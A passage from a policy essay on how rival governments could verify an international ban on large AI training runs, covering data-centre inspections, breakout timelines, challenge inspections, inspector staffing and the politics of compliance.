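A sample of 300 would therefore do much to enforce a ban at 10^27 FLOP. To finish a run of that size within a few months, the operator would need cards in hundreds of racks, and the inspectors would almost certainly find one. The same sample would do little to enforce the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, because eight racks could reach it in less than a week.

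Repeated sampling helps only against alterations that stay in place. With 300 new checks every month, inspectors would have a 97% chance of finding one of the eight trays within a year, but by then the forbidden run would probably be long over.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise an altered tray when they see one. If they overlook half of the altered trays they check, the 95% falls to 78%. They would need a reference tray that experts from both sides had taken apart, and they would have to choose the trays on the spot so that the operator had no time to remove anything. If each check took 20 minutes, 300 checks would take 100 hours of work and 3,000 would take 1,000 hours, and each tray would be out of service while it was open.

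### Tracing the cables and fitting the throttles

The inspectors also follow every cable, because a hidden card is useful only if it can reach another rack. According to SemiAnalysis' *100000 H100 Clusters*, companies generally divide a large site into "islands" of chips and use longer-range optical modules to connect the islands, at lower speeds than the links inside each one.

Because of this layout, inspectors can look for switches and long-range optical modules. In an ordinary cluster, traffic between racks passes through switches, which are large, few in number and hard to disguise. A long-range optical module suggests that a cable goes further than the next row of racks, and the operator should be able to explain where the cable ends.

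The inspectors then have the operator's technicians remove the fast network, leave one outgoing connection per rack and put a throttle on it. If each government insists on its own throttle, the site needs about 880 of them. To test a throttle, a technician can send meaningless data at full speed and check that it comes out no faster than the cap. The inspectors can also unplug a rack's outgoing connection for a minute. If the rack still responds to users' requests, it must have another connection, though a careful operator who was cheating would switch off a hidden link during the test.

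Lucid adds purpose-built enclosures for the servers and measures against wireless links, but leaves a full analysis of physical security for later. Nobody has published a trial at a working data centre, so estimates of the time and staff needed for a site of this size are guesses.

### Seals and cameras

Once the wiring is right, inspectors need to know if anyone changes it. They could put seals on the racks, the throttles, the plugs of the remaining cables and the empty sockets. A seal would break or change visibly if someone tampered with it, but it would not stop a technician from opening a door. Cameras would point at the backs of the racks, where the cables are, and not at the operators' screens.

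The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already works this way on a large scale. Scher and colleagues cite its figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals worldwide.

Much of what the IAEA seals can stay shut for months, but equipment in a data centre often needs repair. While training Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly caused by hardware. At the same rate, the example site would have about 15 a day, although a restart would fix some of them. An inspector would have to watch each repair and replace the seal, or the operator would have to leave broken trays alone until the next visit. With weekly visits, roughly 100 of the 8,000 trays might be waiting for repair by the end of the week, or a little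 over 1% of the site's capacity. Operators could probably tolerate that, so repairs alone do not require inspectors to be on site all the time.

### How long a breakout would take

The stronger argument for keeping inspectors on site permanently is that a site could complete a forbidden run quickly. Lucid Computing estimates that a rack performs 2.88 × 10^17 operations a second in training, so 32,000 chips perform about 1.3 × 10^20. If their fast links were restored, those chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about two hours and 10^27 in about three months. The table applies the same estimate to other sites, starting with one as large as Beam's pre-training cluster.

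| Chips reconnected | 10^24 FLOP (MIRI limit) | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,144 | 11 hours | 18 days | 15 months |
| 32,000 | 2 hours | 3.4 days | 3 months |
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 26 hours | 29 days |

These times may be too short by a factor of two, because Lucid starts from a peak speed that seems to assume the chips can skip half of the arithmetic, which developers can rarely do in training. The shortest times are also unrealistic because training steps have to happen one after another. Reaching 10^24 FLOP efficiently takes about 1.8 trillion tokens of text. If each step processed 40 million tokens, the run would need 45,000 steps. Finishing in two hours would leave about a sixth of a second for each step. At one step a second, the run would take half a day.

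The operator would also have to reconnect the racks. One fast cable per rack might be enough to start. If the old cables and switches were still in the building and each connection took ten minutes, ten technicians could connect 440 racks in a working day. Inspectors could make reconnection harder by taking the switches and network cards out of the country. A government that planned to leave the agreement would then have to buy replacements secretly beforehand, and intelligence agencies could look for those purchases. If the government still obtained the replacements, installing them would take only days.

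How hard it must be to reconnect the chips therefore depends on the limit. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take long enough to give other governments months to respond, so a day or a week of rewiring would make little difference. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the rewiring would take as long as the training, and together they might take less than two days. Changing the cabling could not extend that to the weeks or months needed for diplomacy. To get that much time, governments would have to rely on locks built into the chips, use licences that expire within days, or destroy chips.

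### Permanent presence or surprise visits

If inspectors arrived unannounced, at random times, once every 30 days on average, a site that reconnected its racks for three months would have a 95% chance of a visit during that time. The chance would be 6% if it reconnected them for only two days.

Seals improve on this because inspectors can see at their next visit that one has been broken, but by then the model already exists. At one byte per parameter, a model of 90 billion parameters fits on a large memory stick, so an inspector who arrives two weeks late is very unlikely to find every copy.

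Surprise visits, backed by seals, could thus enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP fairly well, but a limit of 10^24 FLOP requires constant monitoring. Inspectors could live nearby and work in shifts, or the site could have live cameras and a team close enough to arrive within an hour. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires continuous checks on site. Their precedents include American nuclear power plants, which each have two resident government inspectors, and American slaughterhouses, which may operate only when an inspector is present.

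The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a weaker arrangement in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For up to 13 years, each side could keep inspectors at the gates of a former missile factory on the other's territory. The inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile, but they could not enter the factory. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could stop anyone from taking chips away or bringing switches in, but they would not see a technician plugging in a cable inside.

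Permanent inspectors would let other governments know about a breakout within minutes instead of weeks, though they would not slow it down. A government planning a breakout would have to start by expelling the inspectors or locking them out, which would itself be a warning.

### Searching undeclared sites

Even perfect inspections of declared sites would miss chips that a government never declared. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives a median error of about 15% for past intelligence estimates of hidden assets such as tanks and warheads. According to the essay, AI chips would probably be easier to count, but it would still be hard to know whether China had hidden 5% of its computing capacity.

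An agreement therefore needs challenge inspections, which are visits to sites the host government has not declared. Wasil and colleagues describe clues that might justify one, such as heat visible in infrared images, a rise in chip imports that known data centres do not account for, or large payments to chip suppliers. Hosts could hide some of these clues by building underground or pumping waste heat into a lake. The UN scientific advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) still describes hardware as easier to monitor than data or algorithms, because large-scale development needs so much of it in one place.

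Inspectors could also learn from staff. Wasil and colleagues warn that a government could stop employees from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular in-person interviews so that employees don't have to initiate contact. An inspector at a declared site could ask technicians where colleagues had been transferred, or where a batch of switches had gone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, notes that interviews have precedents and need little preparation. How well they work depends on whether people who know about a violation can lie convincingly.

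Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a challenge inspection would work as follows:

1. A government presents credible information about dangerous AI activity at a site.
2. The executive council, initially the United States and China, approves the inspection by consensus.
3. The host has to give access within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave.
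4. Inspectors whom both the host and the requesting government have approved carry out the visit.

In a day, an operator could erase every drive in the building but could not remove hundreds of racks unnoticed. The chips left in place would be sufficient evidence, since the rules forbid large undeclared clusters. At a small site, however, the operator could remove the chips too. The 160 H100s that could reach 10^24 FLOP in six months fit in 20 servers, which a single lorry could carry away before anyone was watching the gate.

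The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. That might be enough to check every suspected site with 10,000 chips or more, but it would be far too few to search for clusters of 100, which could be in almost any commercial building.

The consensus rule is a bigger weakness, because it lets the United States and China each veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote to stop it. The United States and China might never accept that rule for their most secret sites. As a partial remedy, Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as governments do in nuclear non-proliferation.

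### What inspectors could learn

Inspectors can check a site's wiring without seeing a model or a customer's message. Cables, switches and seals are visible from the outside, and the traffic through a throttle can stay encrypted. Before the inspectors open a tray, the operator's staff can switch it off, which clears the chips' memory, and remove its storage drives.

If the agreement also requires recomputation, the operator keeps the records and the verifier holds only fingerprints of them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates that a year of records from a cluster producing 200 million tokens a second would take up 1.26 billion GB. The hard drives to store them would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the price of such a site.

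Inspectors would still learn how many chips a rival has, how it arranges and cools them, where the power comes in and which racks are busiest. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that even the volume of traffic could reveal something about the models, although they think operators could easily prevent this. Some companies publish details of their clusters, as Beam's developers did, but the operators of a military site would not, and what an inspector learned there would also help in planning an attack on it.

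An inspector who can touch the equipment could plant a small transmitter or other device, so the operator's staff would want to escort every visitor, examine every tool and do all the unplugging themselves. But a dishonest operator could exploit each of these precautions. Staff who remove the drives before inspectors look inside could also remove a wireless card hidden in a drive's casing, and staff who choose the route through the building could steer inspectors away from a room. Giving inspectors more access therefore makes it harder for the operator to cheat but easier for inspectors to spy, and no procedure completely removes that trade-off.

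The draft by Scher and colleagues seems inconsistent about what information may leave a data centre. During a challenge inspection, inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, and inspectors who approve a permitted training run may not take data or storage devices off the site. Yet the technical body that runs the inspections must give the United States and China everything it collects, unfiltered. This gives each government the evidence it needs to reach its own conclusions, but an operator would have to assume that anything an inspector wrote down would reach a rival's intelligence services.

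Better equipment could reduce how often inspectors need to enter a data centre. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of the report's schemes relies on installing devices built only for verification, which experts from both sides would vet thoroughly and restrict in what they can do. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the current technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, so an agreement signed soon would depend heavily on people.

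### After an alarm

Most alarms would have innocent causes. In their trial, Sarbakysh and Moskvin exceeded their own limit just by loading a model. A camera can fail, a throttle can break, and a technician can break a seal or plug a cable into the wrong socket. Operators could prevent many false alarms by announcing model loads and repairs in advance. Inspectors would then compare each alarm with the log and investigate only those that didn't match.

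Inspectors would have to act quickly, because the example site could perform 4.6 × 10^23 operations in one hour, almost half the MIRI limit. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. This is quick for arms control, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days. But in five days, 32,000 chips could perform 5.5 × 10^25 operations, more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, so the chips would have to be off while the governments talked.

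Under Article VII of the draft, if the technical body decides its methods can't give enough assurance that chips are not doing forbidden work, the operator must power them off, and inspectors or approved devices must keep checking that they stay off. Nobody has to prove a violation first. However, the article sets no deadline for powering the chips off, and at these speeds a deadline is as important as the requirement itself.

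OpenAI has adopted a much faster timetable for its own research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company designed its monitoring tools to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or test. Under the same rule, the example site would stop before it reached 10^24 FLOP.

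OpenAI has also shown that a developer can stop large jobs and restart them later. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 while it tested and strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. At the time of the announcement, it was still holding back its largest planned run, but smaller training runs and tests continued.

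OpenAI's halting of its own work is good evidence that stopping is feasible, but OpenAI wanted to stop. Inspectors facing an unwilling operator would need a power cutoff that the operator's software could not override, such as a lockable circuit breaker for each rack. They would also need enough people or guards to prevent anyone from switching the power back on.

A false alarm would be fairly cheap if inspectors could limit the shutdown to a few racks. At $3 per chip-hour, the middle of Lucid Computing's range, a rack costs about $200 an hour and the whole site nearly $100,000. Five days without power would cost about $26,000 for one rack and $11.5 million for the site, not counting harm to customers. Inspectors could start with the racks that set off the alarm and shut down the rest only if they found signs that other racks were involved.

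A government might also use alarms to disrupt a rival's AI services. To guard against abuse, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If the host were one of them, it could block a shutdown until the training run finished. One compromise would let either side's inspectors cut the power for a few hours on their own authority but require a third party's agreement to keep it off.

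If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaint goes to the executive council. Under the draft, the council can demand more monitoring, make the government give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what Scher and colleagues call protective actions. These include seizing chips, sabotage by hacking and military strikes. They are a last resort, and except in emergencies a government should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

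The council makes these decisions by consensus too, so it could not act against the United States or China without the accused government's vote. In a dispute between the two, the penalty for either would in practice be whatever the other did on its own. The draft allows any member to take protective action if it has credible evidence and publishes its reasons. The council reviews the action afterwards.

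Scher and colleagues cite the sabotage of Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 as precedents. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so an attack on a Chinese or American data centre would be far more dangerous, and both governments would know this when deciding whether to cheat. Sanctions are less risky but take months to have an effect, and the example site could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about that time.

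## Who the inspectors would be, and which countries would send them

Rival governments will act on an inspection report only if they trust the people who wrote it. An agreement therefore has to settle who employs the inspectors, who may reject them and whom they answer to. No one has recruited inspectors for an AI agreement, but to check weapons and restricted exports, governments have hired international civil servants, let rivals inspect each other, paired inspectors from two countries under a joint agency, and relied on national officials or private auditors.

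### An international civil service

The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, employ their own inspectors. Their staff come from many countries and must not take instructions from any government, including their own. The IAEA has a few hundred inspectors, and Scher and colleagues count more than 700 declared nuclear facilities for them to cover.

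A host government can still refuse individual inspectors. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the agency sends the government each proposed inspector's name, nationality and qualifications. The government has 30 days to reply and can withdraw its consent later. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the agency's director general can take the matter to its governing board.

Iran used its right to reject individual inspectors in September 2023. Rafael Grossi, the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that it had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. Others carried on, but the agency lost people who knew the sites well. A dishonest data-centre operator would also want to remove inspectors who know a site well enough to notice, for example, that its cables have been rerouted since last year.

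Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government can strike names off the OPCW's list of inspectors in advance, but it cannot remove anyone from the team once the OPCW has announced an inspection. The MIRI draft also has lists of approved inspectors, but leaves open whether a host may reject someone after the call for a challenge inspection. The team has only 24 hours to get into the site, so a late rejection could make it miss the deadline.

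The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, bars citizens of both the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection from the inspection team. If the United States or China requested an inspection of the other, the same rule would exclude many of the people who know how large AI clusters work.

An international agency suits an agreement with many members, because a small country has more reason to trust it than an American or Chinese team. But an agency takes time to build. The OPCW's founders spent four years preparing before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and inspections could begin.

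### Rivals inspecting each other

Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each sent their own officials as inspectors and escorted the other's, rather than using an international agency. Each could list up to 200 inspectors for visits and another 200 for permanent monitoring, but at most 30 of the monitors could live beside the missile factory they watched. The Pentagon set up its inspection agency in January 1988, five months before the treaty took effect in June. That was enough time because the armed forces had already trained Russian-language linguists and missile specialists.

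The New START treaty of 2010 let the United States and Russia each make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's nuclear bases. The State Department counted 328 inspections by the two countries before the pandemic halted them in March 2020, and they never resumed. Russia withdrew its sites from inspection in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

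After the suspension, both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits, and satellites still gave each side a rough count of the other's missiles. A training ban would not have the same protection, because enlarging a missile force takes years, whereas a site with 32,000 chips could finish a run at the MIRI limit in about half a day. An agreement that relies on inspectors from rival countries therefore needs a rule for when they have to leave, such as switching the chips off until they return.

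### Paired teams under a joint agency

Argentina and Brazil both ran secret nuclear programmes in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1991 they founded ABACC, a joint agency that accounts for nuclear material in both countries. Each country's inspectors check the other's sites. Most inspectors work for their own country's nuclear institutions and join ABACC for a mission. A small permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro, drawn equally from the two countries, plans the missions and evaluates the results. The IAEA also inspects the sites and reaches its own conclusions.

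This arrangement is cheap, and the inspectors understand the technology because they work with it at home. It also lets each country inspect the other directly, while a joint office keeps the records. It may be a better model than the IAEA for an agreement with two dominant members.

Some disputes over secrets remained even with ABACC in place. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende, saying it had to protect its technology. The two sides agreed on a procedure that kept part of the machines hidden but let inspectors check what went in and out. Inspectors who check a pod's cables but not the model running on it would work under a similar arrangement.

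The politics were much easier for Argentina and Brazil, though. Their presidents had visited each other's nuclear plants before ABACC existed, and neither country had nuclear weapons. ABACC is good evidence that a joint agency can preserve trust between neighbours that have already reconciled, but it is little help in judging whether one could create trust between the United States and China.

### National officials and private evaluators

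The United States relies on its own officials to check on its exports in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security has only about a dozen officers posted abroad, but with help from embassies and visiting agents it makes more than a thousand end-use checks a year. These are typically visits to confirm that a buyer exists and still has the goods. In China, under a 2004 understanding, the commerce ministry arranges the visits and its officials go along.

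In October 2022 the Bureau announced that it would put a buyer on its list of unverified companies if the buyer's government blocked a check for 60 days, and that it could impose much harsher restrictions after another 60 days. Chinese officials responded by allowing more visits, and in December the Bureau took about 25 Chinese organisations off the list.

A training ban could use a similar lever. The draft by Scher and colleagues would, by default, allow chip sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders. This would matter a great deal to a country that imports its chips, but less to China as its own production grows.

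Desk research can replace some visits before a sale, though inspectors still have to visit afterwards. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends automated searches of company filings to find hidden owners, but notes that these checks cannot monitor a buyer after the sale.

Private evaluators have recently gained much deeper access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR and three other organisations. These organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

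An evaluator with that access might notice a forbidden training run sooner than an inspector who sees only cables. But the companies chose to invite these evaluators, while a bank has to accept its examiners. The Chinese government would also have little reason to trust an American organisation's report on an American company. Such arrangements are a good way to learn what a resident inspector needs to see, but they should not be treated as international inspection.

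### When inspectors worked with spies

Inspections in Iraq during the 1990s became entangled with intelligence work. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions. Governments lent the commission most of its experts and kept paying them.

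Iraq concealed so much that UNSCOM came to depend on foreign intelligence agencies for information, analysts and listening equipment. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections as cover to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications for its own purposes, and American officials confirmed parts of the story. The inspectors had left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq never let UNSCOM return.

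In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM, its earlier inspection commission for Iraq, with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's head, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in exchange. UNMOVIC also trained a reserve of experts from many countries, so it had people ready when Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002.

The MIRI draft would pass everything its technical body collects to both the United States and China, which is the opposite of what Blix did. Because both powers would receive the same material, neither would gain a special advantage over the other, but both could gain one over a third country that opened its data centres.

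Even strict rules for inspectors do not end suspicion of them. After the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025, Iranian officials accused the IAEA of helping to bring about the attack, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency.

### What the current proposals would do

The draft by Scher and colleagues combines an international agency with inspectors from rival governments. The United States and China would jointly appoint the head of the technical body for a four-year term, renewable once, and executive council members would pay for the body. But the inspectors with the most power would represent the two governments.

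An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to give written approval before any training run above 10^22 FLOP. Either could refuse or demand changes. They would check that the training code used only techniques on an approved list. The draft also suggests placing American and Chinese auditors inside former AI research organisations, and inside projects that are hard to tell apart from forbidden research. The two countries would also interview researchers, and a researcher's own government could supervise the interview.

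These rules apply to every member. A company in France or India would need permission from both the United States and China for a training run one-hundredth the size of the ban's upper limit, while French and Indian inspectors would have no equivalent power over American runs.

Another version of the treaty text, *Article X* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has officials of an international agency carry out challenge inspections. An inspection needs approval from a majority of the executive council, not all of its members. The United States and China would lose their vetoes only if the council had enough other members to outvote them.

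*Plan A* is less specific about institutions. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, chip factories, buyers and data centres register with their government and submit to inspections. The blog compares this to American rules for makers and sellers of addictive medicines. The comparison fits the paperwork but not the harder part, inspection by rival countries, which American pharmacies don't face.

*Plan A* and the MIRI draft offer countries with few chips different rewards for joining. Under *Plan A*, they receive a share of the world's computing capacity. The scenario forecasts that in 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will each have at least a quarter of the leading company's capacity. Under the MIRI draft, only members may buy and keep AI chips, and any member can ask for a challenge inspection. The council can also invite members to join its discussions and see sensitive information,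 but they can't vote unless it makes them council members.

Such countries could also supply inspectors who work for neither power. The precedent in Korea is discouraging. The 1953 armistice assigned teams from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia to watch ports for new weapons. Each side had nominated two of the four countries, and the teams soon split along the same lines. The American-led command expelled them from the South in 1956. For an AI agreement, recruiting individual inspectors through an agency would probably work better than asking "neutral" governments to send teams.

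### How many inspectors

The following is an illustrative estimate, not a forecast. A week has 168 hours, so one post that someone must fill day and night takes a little over four people working 40 hours each. Leave, illness and training raise this to about five. If 200 sites had two posts each, the agreement would need:

200 sites × 2 posts × 5 people = 2,000 inspectors

The number of sites is the weakest assumption. The 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch AI counted would average about 100,000 per site if they were spread over 200 sites. Many data centres are much smaller, so governments would have to move a lot of chips or hire a lot more people.

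| Illustrative arrangement | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|
| 200 sites, two posts each | 2,000 |
| 200 sites, with an American and a Chinese inspector at every post | 4,000 |
| 2,000 sites of about 10,000 chips, two posts each | 20,000 |
| 200 sites with live cameras, and a four-person team on call for every ten sites | 400 |

The totals leave out analysts, challenge inspectors and the technicians who install equipment. Host countries would also need escorts, possibly as many as the inspectors themselves.

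Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. If each of the 2,000 inspectors cost $250,000 a year, including housing and travel, the total would be $500 million a year. Renting the chips in a single 32,000-chip data centre for a year costs about $840 million at $3 per chip-hour. The arrangement with cameras is by far the cheapest, but it works only if a team can reach each site within the hour or so available in a fast breakout, so the sites would have to be close together.

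### Skills, pay and loyalty

Most of these posts require someone who can trace a cable, recognise an undeclared network card and tell whether a seal is genuine. Scher and colleagues estimate that about a million people work for the main AI hardware companies, though only a small fraction are core technical staff. Data centres employ many more technicians.

Approving training runs is different because the inspector has to read the code and spot any forbidden method. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers. If all 2,000 inspectors had to come from that group, the agreement would need 40% of those researchers. Recruiting a few hundred would be more realistic, and a ban would leave many researchers looking for work. After the Cold War, the International Science and Technology Center paid Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so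 that they would not sell their skills. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for keeping AI researchers away from forbidden projects, and hiring some of them as inspectors would serve the same purpose.

Former researchers would bring conflicts of interest. They might own shares in the company they inspect, have friends there or hope to return. American law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they examined until one year after they leave their post. An AI agreement would need a similar rule and a ban on owning AI shares. It would probably also need a longer wait before inspectors could work on related research, since they would remember the training methods they had read about.

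Pay will be a problem, because a mid-level UN professional earns roughly $100,000 a year after tax and a researcher at a leading AI company can earn many times that. Higher salaries would help with recruitment but do less to prevent bribery. A forbidden model could be worth billions to whoever trained it, so an operator could offer an inspector a bribe larger than any salary.

Working in pairs makes inspectors harder to bribe, but only if neither is already colluding with the government being inspected. If an American and a Chinese inspector watch a Chinese data centre that the Chinese government is secretly using for a forbidden run, the Chinese inspector may already be in on it, which leaves one person to bribe or deceive. Two Americans, or an American and an agency employee from a third country, would be safer there. At American sites, Chinese inspectors would take the Americans' place.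 Assigning the pairs at random, shortly before each shift, would give an operator less time to bribe or deceive them.

Inspectors who stay too long can become too friendly with the people they watch. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits a resident inspector to seven years at one plant. The OPCW generally limits its staff to seven years of service, which makes room for new people but also means losing experienced ones. Much shorter postings would lose less knowledge at data centres, because the sites change quickly and technicians can move fairly easily between those with similar racks.

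Governments could start training inspectors now. New IAEA inspectors take an introductory course lasting several months before they work in the field. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of what AI governance could learn from nuclear treaties, recommends setting up an incomplete inspection system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once there is political will. According to the study, the problems would probably be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed, given such preparation and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. Britain and Norway spent years practising how to inspect the dismantling of a mock warhead, though no treaty required it. Two countries could run similar exercises in which inspectors look for an undeclared cable among a few server racks.

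### Espionage and sovereignty

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, but not change anything, and AI systems would help them search this material. Inspectors from a rival country might spy, but the essay argues that there is less to lose than people think, because staff move between companies, researchers share discoveries internally, and state hackers and bribed insiders can probably obtain the rest.

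Giving inspectors a standing right to read everything at a company would catch much that a bandwidth cap misses, including research on better training methods and reinforcement learning, and it could start without new equipment. But the argument that secrets leak anyway is stronger for algorithms than for military plans or customers' data, and a hacker may need months to steal what these inspectors could read at any time. Inspectors who only check cables and throttles would need to see very little of the company's business.

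Sharing secrets equally could make cheating more attractive. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement of *Plan A*, one reader proposed permanently stationing Chinese officials in American labs and American officials in Chinese labs. Another pointed out that if someone discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would learn it at once, and each could then use it in secret. The first reader replied that the main aim was delay, and that publication would be worse.

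A government may also object to foreign inspectors on grounds of sovereignty, even when it has nothing to hide. Yet the United States and China both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention and admit OPCW inspectors to chemical plants. When Congress passed a law to implement the convention in 1998, however, it let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and barred chemical samples from leaving the country for analysis. The same exemptions would make an AI agreement easier to ratify, but they would also make cheating much easier.

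### Rule by two powers

Smaller states would accept inspectors from two countries they could not outvote. Scher and colleagues defend the small council because it would be quicker and would reflect who has power over AI. They also expect that American and Chinese pressure could bring in nearly everyone else. That may be true, but countries that join under pressure have less reason to report violations or help find hidden chips, and the plan depends on both.

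Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have more leverage than such plans assume, because they control essential parts of the chip supply chain. They would bargain for security guarantees, exemptions and access to technology. The two powers might have to give up some seats on the council to secure their cooperation.

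The two powers also need a way to settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of *Plan A*, objects that the scenario has none. When the two sides disagree about a new training method, the president telephones Xi Jinping and they bargain and threaten until one gives in. The critic argues that governments would hesitate to let a rival cripple their economy without knowing what steps would come first. The AI Futures Project replied that it had debated how much structure to impose, that even its loose arrangement would improve on the present, and that it would gladly adopt a better one. But inspectors cannot work without agreed rules of evidence, so someone will have to write at least those.

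### Whether inspection gives anyone a reason to comply

Friedman's main objection, published in July 2026, is that monitoring can reveal a violation but doesn't give a state a reason to keep accepting the deal as technology, leaders and relative power change. The United States might reject terms generous enough for China to accept, while China would see terms that preserved the American lead as containment. Friedman also points out that *Plan A* itself estimates a roughly 48% chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

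A simple calculation separates what inspectors can change from what they can't. A government that expects to do about equally well either way under the deal has a reason not to cheat if:

p × L > (1 − p) × G

Here p is the chance that others detect the violation in time to respond, L is what the cheat loses if they do, and G is what the cheat gains if they respond too late. To deter cheating, L must exceed G if p is 50%, but only a nineteenth of G if p is 95%.

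Inspectors raise the chance of catching a violation (p). They do not determine the violator's loss if caught (L), which depends on what other governments are willing to do, or the gain from cheating (G), which grows if leaders come to believe that superintelligence would give them lasting dominance. A leader who agrees with the MIRI paper that superintelligence would kill everyone sees no gain in building it. So Friedman is right that inspection cannot supply the motive to comply.

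Whether states with a motive for a treaty actually agree to one may still depend on verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that states would not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. They accepted a ban on biological weapons without inspections, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Few governments would have the same doubt about a rival's secret superintelligence project.

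Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections of civilian clusters, and concessions that either side can reverse. Scher and colleagues also describe stages that start with transparency measures, so the two disagree more about whether the last step is achievable than about the first steps.

### Positions in late 2026

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to let the other's inspectors into its AI data centres. However, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in mid-September that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between the two countries' presidents. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged the presidents to use the meeting to buy time for methods of controlling AI to catch up. The Institute for Progress recommended that Washington use its existing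 AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

American policy relies on domestic auditors. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year under a voluntary accord with President Trump. Public opinion might support stronger oversight. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The question was about speed, though, and people who want AI to slow down may not want Chinese officials inspecting American data centres.

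Chinese policy, as Friedman describes it, supports international AI safety but insists strongly on sovereignty and the right to develop. The tone has become more alarmed. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. That danger is a reason to want limits on AI, but the warning does not show that China would admit inspectors.

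AI companies have publicly gone furthest toward accepting outside oversight. In July, more than 1,100 of their employees asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development, and AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators inside AI labs and government power to block risky training, but he opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture". Amodei's evaluators would enforce American law, and admitting inspectors from a rival state would be a much larger step.
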